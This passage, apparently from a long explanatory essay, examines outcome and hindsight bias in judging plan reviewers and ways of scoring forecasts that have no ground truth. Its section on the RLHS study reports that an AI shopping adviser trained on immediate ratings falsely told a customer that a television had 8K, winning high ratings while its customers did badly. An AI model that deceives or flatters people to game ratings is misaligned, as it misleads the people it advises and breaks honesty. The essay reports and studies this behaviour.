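Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The shift was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending. This guessing task is close to what a panel does when it decides what a reviewer should have noticed.

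The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those who did not know the ending. Similarly, one worrying sentence on page 80 may stand out after a plan fails, although the reviewer first read it among hundreds of others.

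### How well the two effects replicate

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

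These are large effects, although most people did not call the decision wrong even after a failure. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said that the ending should not count (*d* = 0.64), but with so few people the true figure could be from 0.21 to 1.08. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants said that the ending should count. Some may have thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes beforehand, which any good doctor does.

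The evidence on Fischhoff's experiments is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, by Seda and colleagues (2025) in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and its combined estimate was only 0.12. The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study, since it also covered depressive symptoms and describes its main result in almost the same words.

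The size of hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is therefore uncertain. Caplan and colleagues directly measured the shift they found, so that doubt does not apply to it. The shift could have come from outcome bias, hindsight bias or both.

### How bad luck lowers a reviewer's score

Suppose two equally good reviewers each approve 40 plans, and 30% of each reviewer's plans contain a flaw the reviewer could have seen. By chance, 30 of the first reviewer's plans fail and 10 of the second's. A panel then looks for flaws the reviewers missed. Without knowing the results, it finds flaws in 30% of the plans. If it knows the results, it finds flaws in 45% of the failed plans and 15% of the successful ones, a gap about as large as the shifts in the anaesthetists' judgments.

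| | Unlucky reviewer | Lucky reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plans that failed | 30 | 10 |
| Approved plans that succeeded | 10 | 30 |
| Missed flaws, according to a panel that does not know the results | 12 | 12 |
| Missed flaws, according to a panel that knows the results | 15 | 9 |

The unlucky reviewer now seems to have missed two-thirds more flaws than the lucky one. Her count includes some flaws she could not have seen when she read the plans, and the lucky reviewer's count leaves out some real mistakes.

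The distortion is worse if the panel examines only failures, as often happens. Baron and Hershey note that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. In this example, a panel that looked only at failed plans would find missed flaws in 45% of them instead of 30%, and it would never see the flawed plans that succeeded.

People who know about the lost orders at the veterans' hospital are badly placed to judge how obvious it was in 2020 that a reviewer should ask about an alarm. It may have been obvious, but if the software had delivered every order, few people would have criticised the plan for lacking an alarm.

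### A shopping adviser trained on simulated consequences

Knowing the consequences can also improve a judgment. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. People compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this goes wrong when people rate advice before seeing its effects, because an adviser can then earn high ratings by making customers too optimistic.

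In the main test, an AI model advised customers choosing among three products. Only the model could see each product's features. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its description did not include its resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third set had 8K, and the customer chose it.

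Liang and colleagues changed only when the rating took place. After the conversation, a simulated customer decided what to buy, and the simulation showed whether the product met the customer's requirement. Only then did the rater compare the advice. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. To measure how well the customers really did, they used this score:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
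- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ the price paid

A customer who bought the $1,438 television would score 1, and one who bought the $1,860 television would score 0.77.

With one training method, the model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. The model trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase received a lower rating, 0.41, but its customers averaged 0.18. Customers still averaged 0.12 when a much smaller, less accurate model simulated the consequences. Liang and colleagues explain that the adviser gains nothing by misleading the customer about a result that the simulation produces separately.

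They then tested two trained models on 200 people in an online study. Each person received a requirement, asked the adviser about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the regret rate measured how often they returned it.

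| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two advisers almost equally before they knew the result. Their early ratings of the first adviser did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

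This is good evidence that the second adviser served people better. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, produced all the ratings used in training. Liang and colleagues compared this model with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and the model preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten. But the people gave their preferences after talking to the advisers, and Liang and colleagues do not mention showing them any results, so the check is weak evidence of how people would rate advice once they knew its consequences.

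Raters who see only part of the result can also reward bad advice. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An adviser trained on simulated results mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, and nothing showed that a cheaper model existed. Rejected plans pose a larger version of this problem, because nobody sees their results.

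### Why results helped the shoppers but not the anaesthetists

The customers and the anaesthetists were answering different questions. A customer wants a suitable television and cannot tell from the conversation whether the adviser has recommended one. The adviser knows each set's features, so a customer who finds that the set lacks 8K learns that the advice was bad. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes when the decision maker had information that the judge lacks, because the judge can then infer from the outcome what the decision maker probably knew.

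The anaesthetists had to decide whether a colleague had acted reasonably. Both versions of each case described the colleague's actions identically. They differed in whether the injury later turned out to be permanent or temporary, which added no information about what the colleague had done.

Chance also mattered less in the shop, because a television either has 8K or does not. If an adviser recommends a reliable brand and one set in 50 breaks, the unlucky customer will give good advice a bad rating. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each task, enough for such bad luck to mostly cancel out. Studies of plan reviewers have far fewer cases. More cases would not remove hindsight bias either, because it makes every failure look more predictable than it was.

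Researchers can therefore use results to judge how a plan affected people, but they need another way to judge what its reviewer should have seen. Simulated results are also harder to produce for a complex plan. In the shop, the researchers had a table of every product's features, but no such table exists for a hospital's new records system. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

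### Hiding the result from the panel

AHRQ PSNet recommends that an independent panel assess the process of care without knowing how the patient fared. Asking the panel to disregard the outcome is not enough, because that instruction did not significantly reduce the effect of knowing the outcome in Fischhoff's experiments.

It is less clear how much verdicts improve when the panel does not know the outcome. Caplan and colleagues had no group that was kept unaware of it, and Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their experiment nor the original experiment had one. A panel that does not know the outcome can also disagree or make mistakes, as the experts who judged research proposals did.

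A medical file may reveal the patient's outcome even after the outcome itself is deleted. AHRQ PSNet notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome interpret chest X-rays differently from those who do not. If a radiologist wrote the report after the patient died, deleting the death from the file will not remove its influence on the report. Long files may also increase bias in panels that know the outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* suggests that real investigations may show more bias than short test cases, because clinicians can search the extra material for signs that confirm a bad outcome.

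Plans have an advantage here because a plan exists before anyone carries it out. If researchers keep a dated copy of everything the reviewer received, they can give the panel the same documents.

### Mixing good and bad endings

Showing the panel a mixture of successes and failures does not remove the bias if the panel can see which is which. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands each judged six diagnostic decisions, three with good endings and three with bad ones, assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient, the decisions averaged 6.26 after good endings and 5.25 after bad ones. Most of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process rather than the result, so a panel that writes only about process may still be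 influenced by the ending.

Showing reviewers both endings of the same case does not fully stop the outcome from affecting their ratings. Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. They rated the decision equally in 46% of the pairs, but favoured the successful version in 44% and the failed version in only 9%.

Mixing failed and successful plans and hiding their results work better together. If every plan in the pile failed, the panel can guess the hidden results. A mixed pile prevents this and also includes flawed plans that succeeded. Banham-Hall and Stevens warn that reviewers may overlook errors, and the lessons from them, when the patient survives.

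### Recording reasons in advance

People do not reliably remember what they expected. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in a study that Fischhoff describes estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A plan reviewer who says afterwards that she had doubts all along may sincerely misremember, so researchers should collect her reasons in writing before the plan begins.

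A written record may also help the people who judge her later. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. But the AI auditors preferred research experiments whose predicted event had occurred, which suggests that people who read a record can still be biased by the outcome.

If the panel already knows the result, its members can try to explain how the plan could have ended differently. In an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, a similar exercise reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

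### Asking whether a named flaw caused the failure

If a reviewer has named a specific flaw, researchers need only ask investigators whether it caused the failure. Suppose a reviewer of the veterans' hospital plan had written that nothing would alert a doctor to a lost order. Investigators could trace the harm to patients back to undelivered orders. They would need to know the result to do this, but they would not have to decide how obvious the problem had been.

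None of these studies tested whether the narrower question reduces bias, and some bias may remain even if it does. According to a commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper, the idea of a cause may itself be a product of hindsight, because a chain of events looks more inevitable once people know where it led. The method also gives reviewers no credit for finding a real flaw that happened to do no harm. It rewards reviewers who list every conceivable problem, unless researchers also count the objections that were wrong.

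It also cannot score a reviewer who approved the plan without comment. To score her, a panel that has only the original documents would have to decide whether they revealed the flaw. At the veterans' hospital, that panel would check whether the plan explained how doctors would learn of a lost order. Separate investigators would use the incident records to determine whether lost orders had hurt anyone.

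## Pandemic policies scored by agreement between forecasters

Reviewers of a finished case have a result to explain, but many plans are never carried out and so never produce one. In August 2020, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked forecasters how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save, including some the government was unlikely to try (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). They scored each forecaster by how well she predicted another group's forecasts.

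### Why predict other people's predictions?

Forecasting contests normally compare forecasts with what happened, using a rule such as the Brier score. Statisticians call such a rule proper because forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Organisers can't use it when there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

In reciprocal scoring, researchers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that do not communicate. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median forecast, the more she earns. She has a reason to look for the truth if she thinks the other team is looking for it too.

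Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, which can be any of these numbers. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can match her only by doing it themselves.

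The paper also gives a mathematical version, in which a forecaster cares partly about being right (with weight *a*) and partly about the prize (with weight *b*). Her best answer is then:

forecast = (*a* × her estimate of the truth + *b* × the average she expects from the others) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The model assumes that each person's research gives an estimate that is correct on average, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. A forecaster who knows only her own estimate expects the others' average to match it, so she reports it. Forecasters also do more research when the prize is larger, because a more precise estimate will usually be closer to the others.

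Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster may ignore information she thinks the other team lacks. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it will change the team's median only if she convinces enough teammates.

### Ten questions with answers

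Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned these people to three groups, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, people who had ranked near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments.

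| Group | People | How to win a $100 prize | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Be close to the actual results | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be close to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Be close to the actual results | −0.87 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

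People under reciprocal scoring were more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001), and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people under ordinary scoring (p = 0.40). They also spent about as long on the survey, a median of 44 minutes compared with 41. But the study doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The mean error was 0.06 higher under reciprocal scoring than under ordinary scoring (95% confidence interval about −0.07 to 0.19, by our calculation). Ordinary scoring improved on the control group's mean by only 0.18, so reciprocal scoring could have lost much of that benefit.

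People under ordinary scoring did better on a second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure favours narrow ranges even when the forecaster has good reason to be unsure. Participants answered each question with five numbers, from one they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The measure adds up the squared distances of all five from the result. If the temperature is 75 degrees, someone who answered 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, and someone who answered 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 gets 10. Going by each group's median answers, people under ordinary scoring gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, which may explain some or all of their advantage.

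A bigger limitation is that no two groups predicted each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants could assume the superforecasters knew more than they did, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful. The superforecasters were also trying to predict real events, a connection to the facts that is missing when two teams predict each other.

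### Thirteen policies and two teams

The second study used two teams, with 22 experienced forecasters in the final sample. Over two weeks, they forecast total US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then forecast the total again for each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming the government introduced it immediately. A policy's estimated effect is the difference between the forecasts with and without it. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, and after that could see their own team's discussions and median forecasts.

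The wording "immediately introduced" matters because governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are rising. If organisers only ask how many people will die if there is a mask mandate, a forecaster may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Asking about immediate introduction, with everything else unchanged, removes this problem.

The table shows some of the median forecasts for 2020. The median without a new policy was 285,000 deaths in the appendix and 280,000 in the main text. The appendix also lists estimated reductions, which do not always match the differences between the medians.

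| Policy | Forecast deaths | Reduction from 285,000 | Reduction in the separate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order | 236,188 | 48,812 | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Mask mandate | 255,000 | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 266,800 | 18,200 | 15,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is stable. But like the two Edinburgh radiographers, the teams could agree and still be wrong, since both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and each was trying to match the other.

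Researchers could later check the forecasts of total deaths. About 379,000 people died in 2020, well above the median forecast. For 2021, the median forecast was 110,212, and forecasters typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. About 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September. A forecaster who had expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have been much more accurate than most, but would probably have earned less for that forecast.

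The policy estimates could still be roughly right, because an error in the baseline can affect every forecast equally. Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later studies of similar policies. One study also found that limits on large gatherings did little. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters were judging a stricter order than most US states used, so the comparison doesn't establish whether their ranking was right.

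In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of 15% between report and belief. Seven people said a reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

### The price of seeing a hidden flaw

Suppose two teams estimate the chance that the veterans' hospital will lose doctors' orders if it goes ahead with its new records system. Everyone trusts the vendor's documents and says 10%. One forecaster discovers the hidden queue and now believes the chance is 80%. The organisers pay:

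payment = $100 × (1 − (forecast − target)²)

Ordinary scoring compares a forecast with the outcome, which is 1 if orders go missing and 0 if they don't. Reciprocal scoring compares it with the other team's median forecast, which is 0.1.

| Her forecast | Average payment by outcome, if the chance is really 80% | Payment by the other team's median |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (her true belief) | $84 | $51 |
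| 10% (what everyone else says) | $35 | $100 |

Under reciprocal scoring, she earns $49 more by hiding what she knows. Convincing her own teammates would not help, because they would then have the same reason to hide it. If she thought there was a 20% chance that the other team would also find the queue and move to 80%, her best forecast would be 24% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%), still far below her real belief. The organisers would see two teams agree almost perfectly, with no sign that anyone had found a flaw.

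### Everyone can agree to see nothing

Economists and computer scientists have studied a family of methods called peer prediction, which pay people for unverifiable reports by comparing those reports with other people's. In the original version, each reviewer reports only what she saw. The organisers use her report to calculate the probability that another reviewer will report the same thing, then score that probability as a forecast against what the other reviewer actually reports.

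Suppose a reviewer who sees a flaw should expect another reviewer to see it 60% of the time, and one who sees no flaw should expect another to see one 20% of the time. On average, one reviewer in three then sees a flaw. With the payment formula above, honest reviewers earn an average of about $81. If everyone reports "no flaw" whatever they saw, the organisers treat each report as a 20% forecast that another reviewer will report a flaw. Since nobody does, everyone earns $96. A reviewer who alone reported a flaw would earn $64, so nobody gains by switching.

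Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no one can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is also an equilibrium, but typically not the one that pays best. They show how to change the payments so that honesty usually pays best when there are only two possible reports and the organisers know how the reports should be related.

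People do find the dishonest equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers who received a flat fee were more truthful, but they had little to gain by lying, and answering honestly took no effort, whereas forecasting the effect of a policy does.

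### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a defence in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

People who hold an opinion tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than other people do, so each person should expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. If 10% of reviewers object to the hospital's plan but the average prediction was 5%, the objectors score ln(10/5), or 0.69, while those who approve score −0.05. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method can reward a minority. But if 2% object when the group predicted 4%, the objectors score −0.69.

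Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 invented ones. People whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. This shows that the method can discourage exaggeration, but not that it can find an error most people share. The theory also requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, and it allows equilibria in which people answer dishonestly. Lehmann adds that most tests told people that honesty would pay, so they mainly measured the effect of that promise.

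Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which forecasters take turns, each seeing all earlier forecasts. After every turn, the market has some chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others are paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. If everyone repeats the same number, those others earn nothing. A forecaster who discovered the hospital's hidden queue could raise the forecast to 80% and profit if later forecasters followed her. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that each person's information is independent of the others', given the truth, which is not the case when forecasters all rely on the vendor's documents.

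### From pandemics to existential risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of the gravest threats to humanity. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion and were rewarded both for accuracy and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Some questions covered the next few years, and others covered risks up to 2100.

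By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

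The experts and superforecasters were often wrong in the same direction. Both underestimated AI, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. If a participant had said 60% and the organisers had scored her against the superforecasters, her squared error would have been 0.33, while anyone who copied their 2.3% would have had an error of zero. Scored against the actual outcome, her error would have been 0.16 and the copier's 0.95.

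On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but this time the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. So neither group would have been the better reference group on every topic.

These results do not show whose long-term forecasts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and views on the risks by 2100. Even a strong correlation would not have settled the question, because someone can be good at predicting next year's technology and bad at predicting human extinction. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. It will do little to resolve disagreements about later years if both sides expect the same things to happen by 2030.

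This check also did not test reciprocal scoring itself, because it compared the forecasts with real events. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, by Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, reports a large online experiment on a related method. Lehmann objects that the experiment did not use long-term questions and that every group's average error was higher than random guessing would have produced.

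### A score for a plan that nobody runs

For a study of plan reviewers, the main advantage of this method is speed. Researchers could ask two teams for the chance that a hospital will lose orders if it carries out its plan next month exactly as written, and score everyone within days. They would include "exactly as written" so that forecasters don't assume managers will fix the plan before approving it. The teams could also forecast the chance of lost orders if the plan included an alarm for them. The difference between the two forecasts would estimate how much the missing alarm matters, just as Karger and colleagues estimated the effect of a mask mandate. Like an expert panel, the teams could also assess rejected plans.

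Agreement can also help researchers choose forecasters. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that researchers can identify talented forecasters before any event has happened by measuring how similar they are to their peers. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes such scores as almost as effective as scores based on actual results. Choosing forecasters this way makes sense when the crowd is usually close to the truth, but it would pass over the forecaster who found the hidden queue.

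Researchers have a better option if they can carry out even a few of the plans. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the forecast might never be checked. Researchers could draw one plan in ten at random, run it, and pay forecasters only for that plan, with a prize ten times as large. They should not also pay reciprocal scores for the other nine. If they did, with the same formula and the ordinary prize for all ten plans, the forecaster who found the hidden queue would do best by reporting 17% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%) instead of their honest estimate of 80%.

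When nobody can run the plans, researchers could let a reviewer send her evidence to both teams before they make their final forecasts. If the evidence about the queue convinced the other team, its median would rise and she could report 80% without losing money. The teams would no longer be independent, so researchers should keep their forecasts from before and after they see her evidence. Researchers could then credit her for the change she caused, although she would earn the same credit for a persuasive false alarm.
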